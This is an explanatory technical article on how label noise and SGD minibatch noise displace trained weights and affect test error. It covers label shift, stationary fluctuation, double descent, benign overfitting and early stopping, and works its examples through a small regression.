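# How label noise and minibatch noise displace trained weights, and what this does to test error

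## What are label noise, minibatch noise and weight displacement?

A machine-learning model such as a neural network computes outputs from inputs using adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to bring the outputs close to the labels, which are the answers attached to a set of examples. Ideally, training ends at a minimum, a setting of the weights from which no small change reduces the error on the training set. A real model's weights are rarely at the minimum that correct labels and exact optimisation would produce. Some labels are wrong, which moves the minimum. Most training also estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, and this sampling can keep the weights moving long after they get near a minimum.

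Weight displacement is the difference δw between a model's weights and a reference minimum w\*. It matters in practice because it affects test error, the error on examples not used in training. The literature on this effect can look contradictory. Several papers report that label noise improves a model, although wrong labels damage one, and many practitioners prefer small batches even though they add randomness. One reason is that researchers use the term "label noise" for quite different procedures. Another is that noise has two separate effects. It displaces the weights around a given minimum, and over a long time it can also move them to a different minimum.

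### A regression with two weights

A small example can define nearly all of these terms. Suppose a model predicts a number from two inputs, u and v, as f = w₁u + w₂v. The true rule is y = u + v, so the right weights are (1, 1). The training set has n = 4 examples, with inputs (2, 0.1), (2, −0.1), (−2, 0.1) and (−2, −0.1) and correct labels 2.1, 1.9, −1.9 and −2.1. Across these examples, u varies a lot and v varies very little.

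The residual r of an example is the model's prediction minus the label. Training minimises the squared loss

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ rᵢ²

which is zero at (1, 1) when all four labels are correct.

Two matrices describe the surroundings of a minimum. The Jacobian J holds the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, one row Jᵢ per example. In a linear model a row is simply the example's inputs, so here J is the list of four input pairs. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For squared loss it has two parts, which Arpit (2026), in *TPV*, writes out as

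Hessian = (1/n) JᵀJ + (1/n) Σ rᵢ ∇²f(xᵢ).

The first part, G_train, measures how strongly the outputs on the training inputs respond to changes in the weights. The second part is the model's own curvature weighted by the residuals, and it is zero when the model is linear or the residuals are zero. In the example, the Hessian therefore equals G_train, a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 0.01. A given change in w₁ raises the loss 400 times as much as the same change in w₂. The Hessian's trace (Tr), the sum of its diagonal entries, is 4.01. The trace is the usual measure of how sharp a minimum is.

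Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) searches for the minimum by small steps. At each step it draws a random batch B of b examples and updates the weights by the rule

w ← w − (η/b) Σ rᵢJᵢᵀ, with the sum over the examples in B.

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Unless the batch is the whole training set, the step follows an estimate of the loss gradient, and the minibatch noise is the difference between this estimate and the full gradient. The noise averages to zero over the random choice of batch. Here S is the covariance of the noise, the matrix that describes its size and direction, and C is the covariance of the displacement δw. Notation varies, and *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses C for the noise, Σ for the resulting fluctuation and S for the batch size.

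The example has more data than weights, but large neural networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than data. If we keep only the first training example, every pair of weights on the line 2w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 2.1 fits the data perfectly, so a line of minima replaces the single minimum. Fitting every training label exactly is called interpolation. An overparameterised model can generally interpolate wrong labels as easily as right ones. If the remaining label were 2.5, the model would fit that exactly too.

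### Three meanings of label noise

The most familiar kind of label noise is fixed, meaning that mistakes made in labelling the data stay in place throughout training. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, analyse this case for a small convolutional network. They flip each label once, with a probability below one half set separately for each class, and then run ordinary gradient descent. Each input consists of a signal that depends on the true label and a patch of random noise that does not. The network first fits the correctly labelled examples and assigns the mislabelled ones to their true classes. Later, as the training loss approaches zero, it memorises some of the wrong labels using the noise patches of those examples. They prove that by then, on test inputs that partly reuse the training set's noise patches, the test error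 is at least half the smaller of the two flipping probabilities.

Experimenters add fresh label noise on purpose. In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) compute each SGD step using the label y + Z, where Z is a random number with mean zero, drawn anew each time. An example's label may be too high at one step and too low at the next, so no error lasts long enough for the model to memorise it.

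Fixed and fresh label noise can have very different effects. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) study a network and a data model much like those of the fixed-noise analysis, but flip a small share of the labels independently at every step. They prove that when the signal is weak, ordinary gradient descent drives the training loss towards zero but still has a test error of at least 0.24. With fresh flips, the training loss stays well above zero while the test error becomes very small. The original labels are correct in this setting, and the flips prevent the network from memorising the random patches in the inputs. This result is compatible with the fixed-noise analysis because the two concern different kinds of label noise.

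Introductions to papers often blur the difference between fixed label errors and noise that is redrawn during training. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) and *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) both give as motivation the observation that training with noisy labels improves generalisation. Taken literally, this would mean that careless annotation helps. But the algorithm in the 2026 paper redraws the noise whenever an example enters a batch, and the paper's review of earlier work calls the fixed kind "static label noise".

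The remaining kind of noise, refitting noise, is added to measure a model, not to improve it. Arpit takes a trained model, adds random numbers to its outputs on the training inputs, and briefly trains it further, from the same weights, to fit the sums. Repeating this with new random numbers and recording how far the predictions move each time gives an estimate of the model's sensitivity to label errors. This does not require the original labels. Wainwright (2025) describes a related statistical method in *Wild refitting for black box prediction*. It takes the residuals of a fitted predictor, gives each a random sign, rescales them, adds them to the predictions and fits the whole predictor again. The size of the change is used to derive an upper bound on the predictor's error.

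Fixed and fresh noise are mathematically closer than they seem. Blanc and colleagues point out that fresh noise taking the values +δ and −δ amounts to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains each example twice, once with the label y + δ and once with y − δ. The labels in that dataset never change, as with fixed noise, but no model can fit them all, because identical inputs carry different labels.

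With squared loss, averaging (f − y − Z)² over fresh noise Z gives (f − y)² plus the variance of Z, which does not depend on the weights. Fresh noise therefore leaves the minimum of the average loss where it was and affects training only by moving the weights, whereas fixed noise changes the loss itself and moves its minimum. In classification, even fresh noise changes the average loss when labels are flipped at random, because, as Huang and colleagues remark, random flipping is equivalent in expectation to label smoothing, which trains on softened labels.

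### Label shift and stationary fluctuation

If the first label in the four-example regression is wrong, 2.5 instead of 2.1, the minimum of the loss moves from (1, 1) to (1.05, 2). There, the model predicts 2.3, 1.9, −1.9 and −2.3, and the training loss is 0.01, half the loss at the true weights. Any exact optimisation method will end at (1.05, 2), however small its steps or large its batches. This displacement of the minimum, here (0.05, 1), is called the label shift.

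SGD now starts at the shifted minimum, with b = 1 and η = 0.1. The residuals there are −0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. Drawing the first example moves the weights by (0.04, 0.002), and drawing the fourth moves them by the same amount in the opposite direction. Drawing the second or third doesn't move them. The average step from the minimum is therefore zero, but individual steps can still move the weights away from it. The slope of the loss then brings them back, and new draws move them away again. After many steps the distribution of their positions settles, but the weights keep moving. This continuing movement is the stationary fluctuation.

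When all four labels are correct, the residuals at (1, 1) are zero, so every batch gradient is zero and SGD stops once it arrives. Ziyin and colleagues state more generally that minibatch noise is zero wherever the training loss is zero. A network that interpolates its wrong labels therefore has a label shift but no stationary fluctuation. Adding fresh noise to correct labels under squared loss does the opposite, because it leaves the minimum in place but keeps the weights from settling there.

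Changing the learning rate η changes the displacement from minibatch noise but not the displacement from label noise. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach, 2017) analyzes losses with a single, well-curved minimum. When SGD runs on such a loss with a constant learning rate, the influence of the starting point decays exponentially, and the weights then oscillate with a typical size proportional to the square root of η. Dividing η by four therefore halves the oscillation, which disappears as η goes to zero. The label shift in the example stays at (0.05, 1) for every learning rate.

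Theoretical papers often choose a setting that isolates one displacement, so it helps to check the setting before comparing their formulas. Ziyin and colleagues analyse linear regression with noisy labels, letting the number of examples grow without limit while the number of weights stays fixed. The label errors then average out, so the minimum coincides with the true weights and only fluctuation is left. Arpit's analysis of label noise instead assumes exact optimisation, which leaves only the shift.

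Both are present in the analysis of least squares by Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani (2020), in *The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares*. They replace SGD by a continuous-time random process whose step-by-step version has the same mean and covariance as SGD. The variance of the weights then splits exactly into two terms:

total variance = variance of the noise-free path over label errors + minibatch variance, averaged over label errors.

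The noise-free path is the path gradient descent would follow with infinitely small steps and no minibatches. The split holds at every moment of training, and minibatching does not change the bias, which is the error of the average weights. The terms add up, but they are not independent, because wrong labels that a model cannot fit leave residuals, and minibatch noise consists of residuals. In the example, a single wrong label caused both displacements.

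### From displacement to test error

A displacement of the weights matters only so far as it changes predictions. Let x be a test input with the correct label y, let e(x) = f(x; w\*) − y be the model's error at the reference minimum, and let d(x) be the change in the prediction when the weights go from w\* to w\* + δw. The squared error after the displacement is

(e + d)² = e² + 2ed + d².

For a small displacement the change in the prediction is approximately linear, d(x) ≈ J(x)δw, where J(x) is the row of derivatives at the test input. Suppose also that δw has mean zero, so that displacements in opposite directions balance. Then the average of d is zero and the middle term drops out. Averaging over displacements and test inputs leaves

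expected squared error = bias² at w\* + prediction variance.

Here bias² is the average of e² over test inputs, and prediction variance is the average of d². To compute the latter, rewrite the square of J(x)δw as the trace of a product of two matrices:

(J(x)δw)² = Tr( J(x)ᵀJ(x) · δw δwᵀ ).

The test inputs are independent of the displacement, so each matrix can be averaged separately. The average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over test inputs is G_test, and the average of δw δwᵀ is C. Hence

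prediction variance ≈ Tr(G_test C).

Arpit calls this quantity test prediction variance and writes H_eff for G_test. It is useful because it separates G_test, which depends on the model and the test inputs and requires no labels, from C, which depends on whatever is disturbing the weights. Wrong labels, minibatch sampling, rounding the weights to fewer digits and deleting some weights each produce a different C, but the same formula converts each C into an effect on predictions.

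If the test inputs in the two-weight model follow the same distribution as the training inputs, G_test is also diagonal, with entries 4 and 0.01. Displacing w₁ by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability then gives a prediction variance of 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. Displacing w₂ by the same amount gives 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is 400 times smaller. The label shift of (0.05, 1) moves w₂ twenty times as far as w₁, yet each movement adds 0.01 to the squared error. The length of a displacement is therefore a poor guide to how much it increases the error. Sharpness alone is not much better, because the trace of G_test gives the right answer only when the displacement is equally large in all directions and uncorrelated between them.

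The test inputs affect test error just as much. Suppose that v, which barely varied in training, ranges over ±2 in the test data. Both diagonal entries of G_test are now 4, and the same label shift adds 4.01 to the test error instead of 0.02. The training data constrained w₂ very weakly, so a single wrong label could move it a long way, and that movement changes the predictions much more when v varies widely.

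The training loss above and the test loss of Ziyin and colleagues both include a factor of one half, but Arpit's prediction variance does not. From here on, excess loss means half of excess squared error. A displacement with prediction variance Tr(G_test C) therefore adds ½Tr(G_test C) to the expected test loss, which is 0.02 for the disturbance of w₁ and 0.00005 for the disturbance of w₂.

Tr(G_test C) is a local prediction variance, since it describes the surroundings of one particular solution. Classical statistics more often uses a global variance, which measures how much predictions differ when the model is retrained from scratch many times with new data or new random starting weights. This global variance describes the training method. The two variances agree for label noise in the linear regression that Arpit considers, but they can differ widely for neural networks, where retraining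 may end at a different minimum.

### When displacement can only do harm

Prediction variance is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. If the assumptions hold, displacement around a given minimum therefore never lowers the expected test error. It leaves that error unchanged when all the movement is in directions that don't change the test predictions.

Correct test labels are the simplest case. If the test labels contain errors independent of the training data, the variance of those errors adds a constant to the squared error that displacement doesn't affect. Wainwright removes this constant by defining excess risk as the model's expected squared error minus that of the best possible predictor.

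An experimenter can check whether the displacement is small enough for the linear formula. In tests on synthetic data, Arpit moves the weights one hundredth of the way along the displacement, multiplies the resulting change in outputs by one hundred, and compares it with the change that the full displacement causes. Arpit excludes runs in which the relative squared discrepancy exceeds one in a thousand. When label noise is strong enough to move the weights far from w\*, the linear formula may no longer apply.

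For the label shift, the zero-mean assumption refers to an average over all the label errors that might have occurred. A real dataset has one set of errors and hence one shift, which may by luck cancel part of an existing bias, so the formula rules out a gain only on average. For the stationary fluctuation, Dieuleveut and colleagues show that the mean position of the weights coincides with the minimum when the loss is quadratic, as in linear regression. For other losses, the mean is off by an amount proportional to η. This offset is small next to the oscillation, which is of order √η, but the prediction variance is quadratic in the oscillation and therefore also proportional to η. The neglected middle term 2ed is of the same order as that variance wherever the model already has an error e.

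Curvature of the model has a similar effect. Suppose a model has one weight and outputs w², the reference weight is 1, and the correct test label is 4. The squared error at the reference weight is 9. If the weight is displaced by ±0.1 with equal probability, the outputs are 1.21 and 0.81, and the average squared error is about 8.98. This small, zero-mean displacement lowers the expected error, although Tr(G_test C) predicts an increase of 0.04. The decrease is tiny, and it requires the prediction at the reference weight to be badly wrong. The rule that local displacement only adds error is exact for linear models. For neural networks it is an approximation, which is reliable when the errors at w\* are small.

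Any substantial benefit from noise must come through the bias term, which depends on which minimum serves as w\*. In the regression with a single training example, every point on the line 2w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 2.1 has zero training loss, but (1, 1) has zero test error while (0, 21) has an expected squared test error of 8. Moving from (0, 21) to (1, 1) would lower test error by more than fluctuation could plausibly raise it. Noise cannot cause this move in the linear model, because every SGD step points along (2, 0.1), at right angles to the line. In a neural network, the Jacobian changes from one minimum to the next, so noise can make the weights drift slowly among minima. Damian and colleagues prove that SGD with fresh label noise moves toward a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty on sharpness. This does not establish that the flatter minimum also has the smaller bias, and Tr(G_test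 C) does not measure bias.

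## How far do noisy labels move the fitted weights?

A single wrong label moved the minimum of the two-weight regression from (1, 1) to (1.05, 2). The same calculation applies to any linear regression. Let X be the matrix of training inputs, with a row for each of the n examples and a column for each of the d weights. The labels are y = Xβ + ε, where β holds the true weights and ε the label errors. The errors are independent of the inputs and of one another, have mean zero and variance σ², and stay fixed during training.

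### Fewer weights than examples

When d is below n and no column of X is a combination of the others, the squared loss has one minimum. The gradient there is zero, so Xᵀ(Xw − y) = 0, and solving for w gives

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.

Label errors ε shift the fitted weights by δw = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε. In the two-weight regression, XᵀX is diagonal with entries 16 and 0.04, and an error of 0.4 in the first label makes Xᵀε equal to (0.8, 0.04). Dividing each entry of Xᵀε by the matching diagonal entry gives δw = (0.05, 1).

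Averaging δw δwᵀ over the label errors gives C = σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, so the weights move farthest in the directions in which the training inputs vary least. To turn this into test error, suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. Then G_test is the identity matrix and

prediction variance = σ² Tr((XᵀX)⁻¹).

For Gaussian inputs, the average of this quantity over random training sets is exactly σ²d/(n − d − 1). With σ² = 1, n = 100 and d = 20, the average is 20/79, or about 0.253. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) uses this formula as one half of its analysis.

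The average squared change in the predictions is smaller at the training inputs, where it is σ²d/n = 0.2. With 20 weights, least squares can fit only some patterns of label errors, which on average account for a fifth of the total squared error in the labels. The change is larger at test inputs because a random training set covers some directions less well than others, and the extra movement of the weights in those directions outweighs the reduced movement elsewhere.

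### More weights than examples

When d exceeds n, infinitely many weight vectors fit every label. Gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the shortest of them, the minimum-norm interpolator w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. If the reference w\* is the minimum-norm fit to the correct labels, the label shift is

δw = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε.

Its covariance is C = σ²Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²X. For whitened inputs the prediction variance is the trace of C, and moving the last X to the front inside the trace leaves

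prediction variance = σ² Tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹).

For Gaussian inputs, Belkin and colleagues show that the average is σ²n/(d − n − 1). With 100 examples and 500 weights, this is 100/399, or about 0.251. This model fits every wrong label exactly, yet label errors disturb its test predictions no more than they disturb the 20-weight model's.

Geometry explains both this result and the much worse ones in between. To fit the error in label i without changing the other training predictions, the weights must move along the part of input i perpendicular to all the other inputs. If that part has length hᵢ, the weights must move a distance of |εᵢ|/hᵢ, and Tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹) is the sum of 1/hᵢ² over the examples. The other n − 1 inputs span n − 1 of the d dimensions, so for Gaussian inputs hᵢ² follows a chi-squared distribution with d − n + 1 degrees of freedom, and the mean of 1/hᵢ² is 1/(d − n − 1). With 500 weights,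 hᵢ² averages 401, so a small movement is enough, but with 102 weights it averages only 3. With 100 or 101 weights, values close to zero are so common that the mean of 1/hᵢ² is infinite.

The table gives averages for n = 100, σ² = 1 and true weights of squared length 1. Its bias column shows the error that remains even when all the labels are correct.

| Weights d | Variance at training inputs | Prediction variance | Bias² | Expected squared test error |
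|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.253 | 0 | 0.253 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | infinite | 0 | infinite |
| 110 | 1 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.251 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The rise towards d = n and the fall beyond it form the peak of the double descent curve. Before that rise, test error often falls as a small model gains useful weights. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains the fall beyond the peak by the length of the weight vector. A model with more columns can spread the same fit over more, smaller weights, which makes the vector shorter.

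Real label errors are often correlated, for example when one careless annotator labels a whole batch. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Prediction Risk and Estimation Risk of the Ridgeless Least Squares Estimator*, prove that this correlation does not change the interpolator's expected variance when the inputs have enough symmetry, as independent Gaussian inputs do. Only the average variance of the errors matters, and it replaces σ². They also fitted wage data on 1,415 groups of Californian workers with 209 to 2,182 regressors, adding noise with varying correlation but the same total variance. The error curves almost coincided, especially beyond the peak. The theorem requires errors that are independent of the inputs, so it does not cover annotators who confuse two similar-looking classes.

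### The bias that remains with correct labels

The minimum-norm solution is a linear combination of the n training inputs, so it misses any part of β outside their span. For whitened Gaussian inputs, the average bias² is ‖β‖²(1 − n/d). With 500 weights and 100 examples, four fifths of the squared length of β lies outside the span on average. The total error is 1.05, slightly worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero, although the prediction variance is only 0.251.

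This bias comes from w\* itself, not from label noise. Arpit removes it by assuming that the true weights lie in the span of the training inputs, which is reasonable for isolating the label shift but would rarely hold for random inputs. Without this assumption, a falling prediction variance does not imply a falling test error. For example, adding whitened inputs with no predictive value would shrink the variance to zero while the model lost its ability to predict.

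The second descent can still reach a lower test error than the best small model when the added inputs carry information. In an example from Belkin and colleagues, 100 variables matter, the training set has 40 examples, the true weights have squared length 1 and σ² is 0.04. If the model uses a random subset of the variables, the omitted ones act as further label noise. The expected squared error, measured against noisy test labels, is then about 0.67 with all 100 variables. It is 1.04 with no variables and higher with any other number below 40. If the most useful variables were added first, which requires knowing the true weights, a model with fewer than 40 variables would do best.

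Even a large model can have lower test error when it doesn't interpolate the training data. Hastie and colleagues find that for whitened inputs, a well-chosen ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared length of the weights to the loss, always gives lower error than the minimum-norm interpolator. This advantage can vanish when the true weights align with the directions in which the inputs vary most.

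### When overfitting is benign

Variance and bias can both be low when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose that the inputs have 5 strong directions with variance 1 and 10,000 weak directions with variance 0.001 each, and that the true weights are zero in the weak directions. The training set again has 100 examples. The weak parts of any two inputs are almost at right angles, and each has a squared length of about 10. They therefore add roughly 10 times the identity to XXᵀ, which then has 5 eigenvalues near 110 and the other 95 near 10.

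The strong directions contribute about 5 × 100σ²/110² = 0.041σ² to the prediction variance, and all the weak directions together contribute about 0.0095σ². The total is only about 0.05σ², even though the model fits every wrong label and so its predictions at the training inputs change by σ² on average. The model does most of this fitting through the weak part of each training input, and a new input has almost no overlap with those parts. The weak directions also act like a ridge penalty of 10 on the strong ones, which shrinks the fitted strong weights by about 9 per cent and adds a bias² below 1 per cent of ‖β‖².

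Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, work out when this happens in general. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two effective ranks describe the directions that remain after the first k:

r_k = (Σ λᵢ)/λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ λᵢ)²/(Σ λᵢ²), with all sums over i > k.

Both equal the number of remaining directions if these have equal variance, and both are smaller if a few directions dominate. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. The theorem's upper and lower bounds on the label-noise part of the excess squared error are both of order

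σ²(k\*/n + n/R_{k\*}),

provided k\* is a small enough fraction of n. If it is not, the expected excess error is at least a constant multiple of σ². In the example k\* is 5 for any reasonable value of the constant and R₅ is 10,000, so the expression gives 0.05 + 0.01, close to the direct calculation.

Overfitting is benign when three ratios, k\*/n, n/R_{k\*} and r₀/n, go to zero as n grows. When k\*/n is small, few directions need ordinary estimation. When n/R_{k\*} is small, the label errors are spread over many directions. When r₀/n is small, the total variance of the inputs is small compared with n times the variance of the strongest direction, which limits the bias. In the example, r₀ is 15.

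These requirements are in tension because there must be many small variances, but their sum must stay small. For inputs with infinitely many directions and fixed variances of the form 1/(k^α ln^c(k+1)), Bartlett and colleagues show that overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and c exceeds 1. Overfitting can be benign under much broader conditions when the number of directions is finite but grows with n. For example, the variances can decay exponentially if every direction also has a little independent noise, the number of directions grows faster than n, and the noise's total variance grows more slowly than n without being exponentially small.

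Ranade and Sahai (2026) give an example in *The Fourth Quadrant* where r₀/n is too large. One informative direction has variance 100, and 50,000 uninformative directions have variance 1. All labels are correct. With 500 examples, r₀ is 501, and the interpolator gives the informative direction only half the correct weight, which makes its test error about 0.25. The best combination of the training inputs reaches the same error with about 15 examples, but only by overshooting the training labels.

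A model has fewer directions in which to fit label errors when the data are low-dimensional. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all results on benign overfitting in neural networks require an input dimension well above the number of examples, and it studies the more common case of a fixed dimension.

### Replacing the inputs with a Jacobian

A neural network is nonlinear in its weights, but a linear approximation around the fitted weights is enough when the label errors are small. Arpit starts from weights w\* that fit the correct training labels exactly, adds errors ε to the labels, and approximates the new training outputs by f(w\*) + Jδw, where J is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights at w\*. The weight shift δw then minimises ½‖Jδw − ε‖². Setting the gradient to zero gives JᵀJδw = Jᵀε, which is the linear regression equation with J in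 place of X.

The singular value decomposition of the Jacobian solves this equation for any number of weights and examples. The decomposition is J = U diag(s₁, …, s_q) Vᵀ, where q is the rank of J and the sᵢ are its singular values. Each column vᵢ of V is a direction in weight space, and the matching column uᵢ of U is a pattern of outputs across the training examples. Both have length 1. Moving the weights one unit along vᵢ changes the training outputs by sᵢuᵢ, so the training data determine the weights poorly along vᵢ when sᵢ is small.

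To fit the part of the label errors that follows pattern uᵢ, the weights must move along vᵢ by uᵢᵀε/sᵢ. The shortest solution has no other movement:

δw = Σ vᵢ (uᵢᵀε)/sᵢ.

Each uᵢᵀε has variance σ², and different ones are uncorrelated, so the displacement along vᵢ has variance σ²/sᵢ². How much this matters for test predictions depends on Bᵢᵢ = vᵢᵀG_test vᵢ, the mean squared change in test outputs for one unit of movement along vᵢ. Multiplying and summing gives

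prediction variance ≈ σ² Σ Bᵢᵢ/sᵢ², with the sum over the q directions.

In the two-weight regression, the training data determine w₁ well (s₁² = 16) and w₂ poorly (s₂² = 0.04). If the test inputs are distributed like the training inputs, B₁₁ is 4 and B₂₂ is 0.01, so the two terms Bᵢᵢ/sᵢ² are 4/16 and 0.01/0.04, which both equal 0.25. If v instead ranges over ±2 in the test data, B₂₂ rises to 4 and the second term rises to 100.

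### Four regimes and a disputed limit

The formula assumes that training runs to the end and the shift stays small. Arpit distinguishes four cases by how fully the model fits the label errors.

If the rank q is below n, as in a narrow network, the model can reproduce only some patterns of label errors. The prediction variance at the training inputs is then σ²q/n. For the linear model with 20 weights, this variance is 0.2σ².

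A penalty of (γ/2)‖δw‖² keeps the weights near w\* and reduces the fit even when q equals n. It multiplies the movement along vᵢ by sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + γ), so it mainly reduces movement along the poorly determined directions. With γ = 0.04 in the example above, the movement of w₂ halves and its term falls from 100 to 25, while the movement of w₁ barely changes. The penalty adds no bias here only because it pulls towards w\*, which already fits the correct labels. In ordinary training nobody knows w\*, and a penalty that pulls towards zero does add bias.

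Without a penalty and with q equal to n, the linearised network's training outputs change by exactly the label errors ε, so the variance at the training inputs is σ² whatever the architecture. Arpit argues that the test variance is also σ² if training and test inputs have the same distribution and the Jacobian's averages converge. Bᵢᵢ is then about sᵢ²/n, so each of the n directions contributes σ²/n, for a total of σ².

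The argument assumes that G_train approximates G_test along each direction vᵢ, but drawing the training and test data from the same distribution does not guarantee this. In the linear model with 500 weights, both matrices have an average trace of 500. The trace of G_test is spread evenly over 500 directions, while that of G_train lies entirely in the 100 directions that the training inputs span. In those directions, sᵢ²/n averages 5, whereas Bᵢᵢ is 1. The actual test variance is 0.251σ², consistent with Arpit's own result for linear regression, which is about σ²n/d when d is much larger than n. Closer to the peak, at 110 weights, the test variance is 11.1σ². It equals σ² only at 201 weights. The approximation is safe when examples far outnumber the directions to which the outputs respond, but such a model generally cannot interpolate.

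The linear formula may fail when the noise is large. Arpit tested synthetic data with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and found that the training variance levelled off near σ² while the test variance kept falling with width, in line with the formula. Arpit attributes the gap between the two variances to the large displacement. Interpolation is a simpler possible explanation, because in the linear model the same gap appears at every noise level once the model fits all the labels.

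### What width contributes

Double descent suggests that wider networks, which have more weights, should be less sensitive to label errors. Arpit supports this with theory on very wide networks. The matrix JJᵀ, known as the neural tangent kernel, hardly changes while such a network trains, and its smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive bound. The singular values of J therefore stay away from zero, which rules out the huge terms that produce the double descent peak.

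As width grows, the prediction variance approaches a nonzero level determined by the data and the architecture. Small singular values matter only relative to Bᵢᵢ, because doubling every derivative of the network multiplies both Bᵢᵢ and sᵢ² by four. The change in a test prediction is J(x)Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ε, which depends on the weights only through inner products between Jacobian rows. These inner products approach fixed functions of the inputs in the infinite-width limit, so adding width is not equivalent to adding independent input coordinates in the linear model.

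A fixed Jacobian also limits what the network can learn from correct labels. The 2026 paper *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* reviews this theory and notes that if the inputs have no preferred direction and the number of examples is proportional to the input dimension d, such a network can learn only the linear part of the target function. Learning a polynomial of degree ℓ takes on the order of d^ℓ examples. Low sensitivity to label errors therefore comes with a large bias for any complicated target.

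Infinite-width theory predicts that linearising a network approximates it accurately. In *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information*, Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021) found that this did not hold for realistic architectures in general, but did hold for pre-trained networks. This favours linearising around trained weights over random initial ones. They used the linearisation to compute how much each training example moves the weights and predictions, and found that mislabelled examples were more influential.

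The claim that large networks have well-conditioned Jacobians did not hold for MobileNetV2, an image classifier. When Arpit tried to compute its label shift with 2,000 to 4,000 training examples, the scales in the spectrum of JJᵀ spanned 10⁶ to 10⁸. The iterative solver failed to converge in nearly every setting, even with a ridge penalty. Wider networks were less sensitive in Arpit's experiments, but a uniformly well-conditioned Jacobian cannot explain this for a network like MobileNetV2.

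### Fixed label noise in recent studies of training

The formulas so far compare solutions at the end of training. Networks tend to fit wrong labels last, so stopping early might avoid the damage. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) work out exactly whether it does for kernel methods, which behave like networks with a fixed Jacobian. In their model, a linear rule determines most labels, and a fraction p of the training labels are set by coin flips.

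In high dimensions, each kernel in their family acts as a linear part, which learns the rule, plus a diagonal part, which can fit any label at all. Let κ be the ratio of the diagonal part to the linear part. At the end of training, κ works as a built-in ridge penalty on the rule, just as the 10,000 weak directions did in the example above, even though the training loss reaches zero. The best value is

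κ_c = π/(2(1 − p)²) − 1,

which is the ratio of the label variance that a linear predictor cannot explain to the variance that it can. For 10 per cent random labels, κ_c is about 0.94.

If κ is below κ_c, test error reaches its minimum before interpolation and then rises; otherwise it falls until the model fits the last wrong label. At κ_c, the interpolating solution has a lower test error than any other kernel in the family reaches at any point in training. If κ is too small, an explicit ridge penalty can still reach this minimum, but early stopping falls slightly short. These effects may be small. For a kernel whose threshold lies at 26 per cent random labels, the reported gains from early stopping are a few tenths of a percentage point.

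Their experiments with neural networks gave similar results. They trained on 2,800 cat and 2,800 dog images with correct labels and 1,400 car images randomly labelled cat or dog, then measured errors on new cats and dogs. Small and shallow networks made more errors as they fitted the cars. Larger and deeper convolutional networks reached their lowest test error after fitting every random label, and it barely rose afterwards. The pattern was the same when the randomly labelled images were cats and dogs, so it doesn't depend on the cars looking different. Because these experiments compare points within the same training run, they show that late fitting does little further harm to the larger networks, but not how much better those networks would have done with correct labels.

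In less specialised networks, test accuracy still peaks early and then declines. In the multilayer perceptrons of *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), it peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before the networks began to memorise wrong labels at around epoch 10, and then fell as memorisation progressed. By epoch 200 they had fitted 96 to 98 per cent of the corrupted labels but had not quite interpolated the training set.

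Model size matters as well as training time. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports double descent in networks trained on arithmetic with wrong answers, across several optimisers and activation functions. Past the peak, larger models generally did at least as well as smaller ones, although their accuracy levelled off with some activations. For random-feature models, which train only the last layer of a random network, *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) finds that the largest models have the lowest error only when label noise is not too strong.

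Many interpolating networks show tempered overfitting, which is between benign and disastrous because their error stays above the optimum but bounded. *Deep lifts* (2026) proves a guarantee of this type for regression when a fraction of the labels is corrupted. Its bound on test error levels off at a value proportional to that fraction and to the network's width, up to logarithmic factors. Since this is an upper bound, it does not show that wider networks do worse.

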